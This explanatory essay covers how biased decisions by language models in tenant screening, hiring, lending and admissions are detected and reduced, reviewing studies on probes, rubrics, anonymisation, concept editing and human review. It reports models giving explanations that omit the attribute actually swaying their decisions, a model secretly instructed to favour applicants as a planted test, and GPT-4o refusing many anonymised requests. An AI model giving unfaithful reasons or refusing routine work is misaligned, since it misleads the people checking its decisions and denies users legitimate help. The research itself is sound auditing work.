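Suppose a model judges 1,000 tenants twice, once with a northern address and once with a southern one. It accepts 60 of them only with the northern address and 30 only with the southern one, so the acceptance rates differ by 3 percentage points. The statistic is 30² / 90 = 10, and chance alone would produce a value this large less than 0.2% of the time. If 45 tenants had flipped each way, the statistic would be zero, and the flips would look like ordinary inconsistency. Since the program tests many concepts, it divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of concepts. With 50 concepts, the limit would be 0.1%, and the 60-to-30 split would fall just short of significance.

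### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the number of models in which a detail had a significant effect that was mostly left out of the reasoning.

| Task | Applications | Details that helped applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | Being a woman (five models), a Black-sounding name or similar cue (five), speaking Spanish (one) |
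| Loans | 2,500 | Being a woman (five), good English (three), a formal tone (two), belonging to an ethnic minority (two), a minority religion (one) |
| University admissions | 1,500 | Belonging to a racial minority (four), being a woman (three) |

The religion result came from testing Claude Sonnet 4 on two versions of each loan application, with the same financial details but different statements about the applicant's religion. The model approved versions that stated a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed between versions. In one pair, it called the applicant's debts relative to income an insurmountable concern in one version, but said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed them in the other. Either explanation would look reasonable to a loan officer who saw only one of them.

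The effects in hiring were about 3 to 5 points, smaller than the 6 to 12 that Karvonen and Marks found with the same résumés. This fits the earlier finding that asking for reasoning can reduce the gap. About a third of the effects across all tasks had 95% confidence intervals that included zero, so some individual results are less certain than the overall pattern. Still, every gender effect favoured women, and every race or ethnicity effect favoured minorities.

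To find out how much the search misses, the researchers instructed one model to secretly favour certain applicants. The search found 85% of these planted biases and got the direction right every time. But it can find only what the first step suggests. In five runs on the same loan data, it found gender bias every time and the effect of good English four times. A landlord who used it could not be sure that it would suggest choice of supermarket.

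The search counts an attribute as cited even when a model mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast often did this, for example by writing that a detail was "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the detail influenced the decision anyway, the explanation would be false, and the search would still discard the detail as a possible unstated bias. Grok's short list of unstated biases is therefore weak evidence that it judges people more fairly.

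Proxies cause a similar difficulty, because the method detects influences that a model leaves unstated, and a proxy can do just as much harm when the model states it. A model might reject someone because "late payment is more common in the South". If the search were testing zone, it would discard the concept because the model had openly cited it. If the search were testing group, it would probably not treat the remark as a reference to group. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their check doesn't recognise when a stated reason merely stands in for the concept being tested.

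### Looking inside the model

A model can associate a group with a quality even if the association changes no decisions in a test. Researchers with access to the model's internals can look for the association directly.

The simplest way is to look at the probabilities a model assigns to words it might write next. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, applied this to tenant screening. They gave ten open-weight models 260 statements, each written in four varieties of English, and measured how likely each model was to describe the speaker with words such as "reliable" or "risky". For each word, they calculated

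*q* = score(word | variety) − score(word | Standard American English),

where the score is the average log-probability of the word. Because the four versions mean the same thing, any difference should come from the language.

All ten models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative words than Standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, which educated speakers use in formal settings, did better than the American standard in tenant screening but worse when the model was choosing a neighbour or roommate. The models seem to respond to a variety's prestige as well as its association with Black speakers. The test didn't involve any decisions about tenants. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, although two native speakers checked them. Kantharuban and colleagues found that dialect had little effect on the places models recommended, so an association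 in a model's probabilities doesn't necessarily change its answer.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, went further into the network. When a model processes text, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded these for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and for others written by supposed beginners. Subtracting the beginners' average from the experts' average gave a direction, **e**, that should represent expertise. The expertise score of any other text is how far its activations **h** point that way:

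*E* = **h** · **e** / ‖**e**‖.

To check that the direction **e** affected the models' behaviour, the researchers added it to the activations while each model judged 111 résumés for an IT job, each under four names. This raised the hiring rate of the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, from 49.6% to 74.6%, while subtracting **e** lowered it to 24.8%.

They then asked three small models work-related questions from 20 professions, adding a phrase such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm Hispanic". This often changed the expertise score. Gemma 2 2B gave higher scores to users who said they were white or Black than to those who said they were Hispanic or Asian, while the larger Gemma 2 9B gave higher scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The researchers measured how complex the models' answers were, and found that income affected this but race and gender had little effect. Someone who compared only the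 reading level of the answers would have missed most of the differences in the scores.

Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behaviour underestimate the associations inside a model. Their experiment with questions supports this, but only for the complexity of the model's answers. Equally complex answers could still differ in tone or advice.

The hiring experiment supports the conclusion much less strongly. According to the main text, internal signals differed between groups although hiring rates did not, but the detailed results show no significant difference in either. For Gemma 2 2B, the average expertise scores of the four combinations of race and gender ranged only from 34.91 to 35.07. The hiring rates were also imprecise. With 111 résumés per group, each of that model's rates had a margin of error of about 9 points, far too wide to detect gaps as small as those Arcuschin and colleagues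 found.

Tests of a model's internals can miss bias for the same reason. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) examines simple classifiers trained to detect bias from a model's activations. It recommends deciding in advance what size of effect matters and how many texts are needed to find it, and reporting a null result from a smaller sample as inconclusive. Customers of commercial models usually can't see the activations, so in practice this kind of inspection is limited to open models and to the companies that build closed ones.

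### Which method would catch the tenant shortlist

The letting agent's system could go wrong in several ways, and a method that reveals one of them may miss another.

| What happens | What would reveal it | What would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The file includes zone, but the system ignores it | Sharma's test, if *B* is 4 or less | Paired tests, which correctly find no effect |
| The system ranks by zone and says so | Reading its reasons, or changing the address | Changing the name, or the search by Arcuschin and colleagues |
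| The system ranks by zone but credits references | Changing the address, or the search by Arcuschin and colleagues | Reading its reasons |
| The developer deletes zone, and the system uses supermarket | Either Sharma's test or a paired test, applied to supermarket | Changing the address |
| The system combines zone and supermarket, and the agent sets *B* at 10 | Testing the two fields together | Sharma's test on each field |
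| A language model associates group B with unreliability, but this doesn't affect the shortlist | Inspecting word probabilities or activations | Paired tests |

If the agent could run only one test, changing the address would be the best choice because it takes little effort and directly measures whether zone affects the shortlist. Sharma's test would help the agent decide which other fields to change. Neither test would show whether the system gives zone too much weight, which requires comparing how much the system relies on zone with what the evidence supports. If late payment is a poor measure of reliability, every method in the table could miss the problem.

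A rejected applicant has fewer options, because Sharma's test requires the whole set of applications and inspecting activations requires access to the model. But a tenants' group could send two enquiries that differ only in the address and compare the answers, provided it knows to test the address and not just the name.

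## Ways to constrain the choice of proxy

Once an audit shows that zone determines the shortlist, the easiest remedy is to make the request more precise. A system that receives "shortlist reliable tenants" could ask what the agent means before it ranks anyone, for example whether paying on time matters more than staying for the full term. It needn't ask if both readings produce nearly the same ten names, but if the two lists share only four, the agent should choose between them.

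When a system asks a user what a vague word means, the answer has to be something the system can check. In Samad and colleagues' study, models steered some homebuyers by race when they asked for good schools and a sense of community. A budget and a maximum commute left less room for steering. A landlord who uses "reliable" as code won't answer honestly, but would still have to give a reason that someone could later compare with the shortlist.

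Suppose the agent replies that "reliable" means paying on time, and tells the system to select applicants with stable incomes. Zone then no longer affects the selection, and most of the disparity disappears. But the shortlist includes 80% of group A and 60% of group B, and the resulting ratio of 0.75 is still below four-fifths because stable incomes are less common in group B, however precise the criterion is.

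The agent could also state how much each criterion should count. When Wu and Xiao gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the exact scoring formula, useless proxies stopped affecting its choices. But few people could write a formula for how reliable a tenant will be, let alone how promising a student is.

### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric lists the criteria that matter without fixing their weights. Isley and colleagues built one with the staff of the master's programme whose applications they had used to study biased labels. It has 396 measures, 335 of them on academic record, such as grades in microeconomics. The rest cover recommendation letters, essays and work history. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored every application on each measure. A statistical model with no access to the text of the applications then learned from the admissions officers' scores how to weigh the measures.

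The researchers again raised men's scores and lowered women's before training. With ordinary embeddings, the largest bias had left almost no women in the admitted class. With the rubric, changing an applicant's apparent gender made virtually no difference to the prediction, however biased the training scores were. The share of women admitted stayed stable, and the admitted classes had higher true scores than with any other method the researchers tried.

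Discarding most of the text helped because the training scores were biased. A model that received both the rubric scores and the embeddings was better at predicting the biased scores but worse at predicting the true ones. This fits Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' finding that an extra input can do harm when the label is wrong. Once a model has the rubric scores, the rest of the text adds little information about an applicant's quality, but it still reveals gender, which helps predict the bias in the training scores.

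The experiment was a favourable test of the rubric, because the "true" scores came from the same admissions officers whose criteria went into it. Other experts might list the wrong criteria. Rivera's recruiters could easily have put rowing on a rubric for culture fit. Bias can also affect the weights. If women are more likely to have worked in public service, a model that learns from scores biased against women may undervalue public service.

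A good rubric also takes a lot of work. The researchers studied the evaluation guidelines, watched officers assess applications, took part in committee discussions, and checked by hand where the language models' scores differed from people's. A landlord with one flat can't spread that work over many applications the way a university can.

### Telling the model what to ignore

Adding a sentence to the prompt is much easier. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored the candidates from 1 to 10. Candidates with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average.

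The researchers then told the models to completely ignore the candidate's name and gender, and not to infer gender from the name. The gap shrank slightly, to 0.14 points, which could be chance. They tried only one wording, but similar instructions also failed in Karvonen and Marks's realistic hiring tests.

Removing the names worked far better, cutting the gap by 0.135 points out of 0.139 in the models that the researchers could compare. This is weaker evidence for anonymisation than it seems, because the name was the only difference between the male and female versions. Without it, the models received the same text twice, and only random variation could separate the scores. GPT-4o also unexpectedly refused 42% of the requests in which a privacy filter had replaced the name with a placeholder, so the researchers had to leave that model out of the comparison.

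### What anonymising leaves behind

Real résumés contain many other clues. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 versions of them. No version had a name, but each listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that people associate with a particular gender and one of four ethnic groups. An Indian woman's résumé might mention Tamil and Bharatanatyam, a classical dance.

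Models identified ethnicity and gender almost perfectly from these details. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 for ethnicity and 0.98 for gender, where 1 is perfect. Languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity. For gender, the model scored 0.47 with only languages and 0.77 once the résumé also included activities. Volunteering and hobbies accounted for the rest of the improvement. Deleting languages might not hide ethnicity, though. The researchers always removed languages last, so they didn't test how much a model could infer from mosque volunteering or a dance class alone.

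The details also affected decisions. Across 18 models, résumés with Chinese or white markers usually did best and those with Malay or Indian markers did worst. The gap between the most and least favoured groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points. Asking for a short explanation didn't reliably reduce it. Some activities could be relevant to a job, such as a robotics club for an engineer. But when only the stated language differed, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models tested, even though none of the adverts required a particular language.

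Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical markers, so a typical résumé would probably reveal less. Even so, an employer who wants anonymity has to remove much more than names, and may lose useful information, such as an applicant's second language when the job involves customers who speak it.

A developer could go further and remove every statistical trace of group membership from the data, which is called orthogonalisation. Isley and colleagues point out that any selection from such data must then take each group in proportion to its share of the applicants:

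*P*(group | selected) = *P*(group).

In the tenant example, each group would make up half of every shortlist, although 57% of the applicants with stable incomes belong to group A. This can penalise a group whose members are better qualified on average, and the researchers warn that it might count as illegal balancing.

### Averaging over the possible values

Instead of hiding an attribute, a user can try every value of it. In Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, a second model rewrites each text once for every value of the unwanted attribute. The method then takes a weighted average of the original model's predictions:

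*f*(*x*) = Σ *w*ₛ *m*(*x* rewritten with value *s*).

If the letting system predicts a 12% chance of late payment for a northern address and 18% for a southern one, averaging the two with equal weights gives every applicant 15%, so zone no longer affects the prediction. The user doesn't have to retrain the model or see inside it. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, averaging with any fixed weights ranks people in the same order as the best predictor that ignores the attribute, although the probabilities may be wrong. In tests on two text-classification tasks and six models, their method often came close to the results of retraining on balanced data.

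The user still has to know which attribute to vary, and the method assumes that the rewriting changes nothing else.

Another risk, shown by the admissions experiment, is that a model can treat two versions of one application identically and still misjudge real applicants. When Isley and colleagues averaged the predictions for the male and female versions of each application, the resulting classes had substantially fewer women and weaker academic preparation than those the rubric produced. The embedding model had slightly favoured female versions before the researchers added any bias. That tilt came from how the embeddings represented the applications, not from unfair scores, and qualified women lost places when averaging removed it.

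### When the model ignores the person too

A model that avoids using someone's race may also discard other information about them. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, measured this with a game involving two urns, one with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue. The model sees one chip from an unknown urn, and another participant reports the colour of a second chip from the same urn. The model has to state how likely the report is to be true before judging which urn the chips came from. Reports are true 80% of the time, but the model isn't told this.

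Let *p* be the share of red chips in the red urn and of blue chips in the blue urn, and let *q* be the probability that the report is true. A report of "red" multiplies the odds in favour of the red urn by

[(1 − *p*) + *q*(2*p* − 1)] / [*p* − *q*(2*p* − 1)].

If *p* is 0.7 and *q* is 0.8, this equals 0.62 / 0.38, or about 1.6. If *q* is 0.5, it equals 1 and the report changes nothing, so a model that answers 0.5 is treating the participant's evidence as uninformative.

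The researchers changed only the description of the participant. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna answered exactly 0.5 for 46% of Black participants and 9% of white ones. In the other sessions, it trusted Black participants slightly more, at 0.85 compared with 0.81. The average trust over all sessions was

Black: 0.54 × 0.85 + 0.46 × 0.5 ≈ 0.69
White: 0.91 × 0.81 + 0.09 × 0.5 ≈ 0.78.

An auditor who excluded the 0.5 answers, treating them as non-judgements, would conclude that the model favoured Black participants. Some of the 0.5 answers included a statement that the model did not adjust for race.

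This pattern varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5 never answered 0.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra gave that answer slightly more often for white participants. The game is also simpler than any real decision. But a landlord's reference could lose its value in the same way if a model disregards it because the referee's race is mentioned.

Further instructions made matters worse. When the researchers warned Luna, at low reasoning effort, that reports are not always accurate, the share of 0.5 answers rose from 34% to 72% for Black participants and from 13% to 37% for white participants. When they told it to treat the description as irrelevant, it answered 0.5 for between 63% and 93% of participants in each group, including those with no description. This made its treatment of the groups more equal, but mostly because it gave so many participants the same answer regardless of the information about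 them.

Feedback worked better. In a version with 12 rounds, the researchers scored each estimate *q* by

score = 1 − (*q* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 if the report was true and 0 if it was false, and revealed the truth after every round. By the last rounds, the gap in trust between Black and white participants was below 0.02 in four of the five model configurations tested. Scoring the estimates without revealing the truth usually made the results worse. A letting agent could provide this kind of feedback only slowly, and only about the applicants who became tenants.

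### Editing the model's representation of a group

A developer with access to a model's internals can try to remove its information about a group directly. Karvonen and Marks used a method called affine concept editing, which changes the activations at each layer of the model. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on texts about people from two groups, such as Black and white candidates, and average the activations for each group. Call these averages **r**₁ and **r**₂.
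2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, **u**, along which the activations differ by group.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: *b* = ½(**r**₁ · **u** + **r**₂ · **u**).
4. Whenever the model processes an application, move each activation **v** to the midpoint: **v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**.

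Suppose the average for white candidates lies at 3 along **u** and the average for Black candidates at 1. The midpoint is 2, so the edit moves activations at 2.7 and 1.2 to 2. It doesn't change what the activations represent in other directions. The researchers made this edit for both race and gender at every layer and every position in the text. Setting the value to zero would be simpler, but it damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they couldn't give valid answers.

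In the realistic hiring tests, gaps between groups had reached 11 percentage points in the open models. The edit usually reduced them to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. The researchers had found the directions using short invented scenarios, but the edit also worked on real résumés, including those where a college was the only sign of the applicant's race.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, and 1.1 and 3.7 for the two Gemma-3 models. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points.

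A recruiter who uses a commercial model through a website can't make this edit, although the model's developer could. Karvonen and Marks tested it on only four open-weight models, and compared only Black with white candidates and men with women. The edit might also miss some proxies. If a model has learned that people in the South pay late, without representing which group they belong to, removing information about group could leave that link intact. For the landlord with a block for retired people, removing age would remove what the landlord asked for.

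### Adjusting a field instead of deleting it

For predictors that use separate fields, Sharma proposes changing a field's values so that they reveal less about group membership. Length of credit history, for example, is useful to a lender but also reveals age, because only older people can have had credit for 40 years. A lender could record everything above 20 years as 20. The field would no longer single out the oldest applicants, but it would still distinguish two years of credit from 15.

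Sharma's adjuster learns such changes automatically. It adds a correction *g* to the original value *x*, based on the applicant's other fields *o*:

adjusted value = *x* + *g*(*o*).

Training looks for the correction that minimises

*D* + *λ* × (average of *g*²).

*D* measures how strongly the adjusted field reveals group membership, using a smoothed version of the highest group share in any region of the field's values. The second term penalises large changes, so a higher *λ* keeps the field closer to the original. The developer needs to know or estimate people's group membership during training, but not when the system is in use.

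Sharma tried this on Californian census data, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. People in the category "some other race" made up about 12% of the data but at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma. A moderate adjustment to the education field cut the group's highest share at any education level to 16% and kept 77% of the predictive value that the field added. That value was small to begin with, since deleting the field lowered the model's accuracy score only from 0.896 to 0.887, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

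The method uses the other fields to cancel the group signal in the adjusted field, so it depends on them revealing something about group membership when combined. The final model still receives those fields and could use them together to sort people by group. In the tenant example, zone helps predict late payment only because it reveals group, so hiding the group would remove zone's predictive value. Sharma adds that it isn't settled whether the law allows developers to use group data in this way.

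### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Developers can also compare whole models. They can train many versions with different inputs and settings, or use adversarial debiasing, in which a second model tries to guess people's group from the first model's output and training penalises the first model when the guess succeeds. If *m*₀ is the current model and *ε* is the loss of accuracy the user will accept, the search is for a model *m* that achieves the

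highest ratio of selection rates, subject to error(*m*) ≤ error(*m*₀) + *ε*.

The table compares four ways of choosing tenants, none of which uses group membership.

| Who gets on the shortlist | Share who would pay late | Ratio of selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the North | 12% | 0.25 |
| Everyone with a stable income | 0% | 0.75 |
| The same people, plus a random sixth of those with unstable incomes | 3.3% | 0.80 |
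| People chosen at random | 15% | 1.00 |

An agent who uses zone can switch to stable income and improve both figures, so *ε* can be zero. But if the agent already uses stable income, reaching four-fifths means adding 50 people, 25 of whom would pay late. Whether that is acceptable depends on *ε*, and the landlord has an interest in setting it low. Sharma notes a common argument that lenders need not adopt an alternative that fails their business objective, however they define it. The legal duty to consider alternatives is also disputed.

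A search also can't use information that isn't in the data. If the file held only zone and supermarket, both of which predict late payment only through group, the expected late rate of any shortlist based on them would be

10% + 10% × (group B's share of the shortlist).

The search would then find no way to reduce the disparity without putting more late payers on the list, even though one phone call to an employer might reveal who has a stable income.

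The choice of label limits the search too. In the hospital system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, a search that judged models by how well they predicted cost would have ranked the fairer model lower, because it predicted chronic conditions instead. A developer who compares hundreds of models on the same records will also find some that look fairer by luck, so the chosen model needs to be tested on new applicants.

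### Leaving the final decision to a person

Many employers rely on a human reviewer to catch a system's mistakes. In a survey cited by the University of Washington, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested how much protection this offers in *No Thoughts Just AI*, by asking 528 people in the United States to choose candidates for interview. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. In every remaining round, the participant had therefore picked either two white candidates and one non-white candidate, or the reverse.

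Participants saw no recommendations in the first round. In later rounds, they saw recommendations they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had set the bias themselves. The researchers based the moderate level of bias on how three real embedding models had ranked résumés. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

| Recommendations | How often they favoured white candidates | How often participants picked more white candidates |
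|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | Equal | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Only non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices matched them almost exactly. Participants resisted a little when the system recommended candidates of only one race, but still followed it about nine times out of ten. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were affected. When the system recommended only non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, they were 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than when they had no recommendations.

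Because the four candidates were equally qualified, participants who followed the system made no obvious mistake. They might have resisted more if the system had passed over a much stronger applicant. They also took part online for $8.65, and no real job depended on their choices, although an exploratory analysis found no clear sign that hiring experience made a difference. But the doctors in the hospital study, who had real patients, also corrected little of their system's bias.

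The University of Washington reports that bias dropped by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link groups with ideas such as high status. The paper's evidence for this is weak. Task order had a significant effect that varied by job type, but no follow-up comparison between individual conditions was significant. An employer shouldn't count on such a test to make reviewers independent.

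Having reviewers choose before they see the system's ranking may help more, since participants showed no significant racial preference without recommendations. But Wilson and colleagues did not test whether people would keep to their first choice after seeing a biased recommendation. Reading every file would also remove most of the reason for using the system, but an agent could read a random sample of applications without the rankings and compare the results. The sample has to include rejected applicants, because a reviewer who checks only the zone shortlist will never see the 240 reliable members of group B who live in the South.
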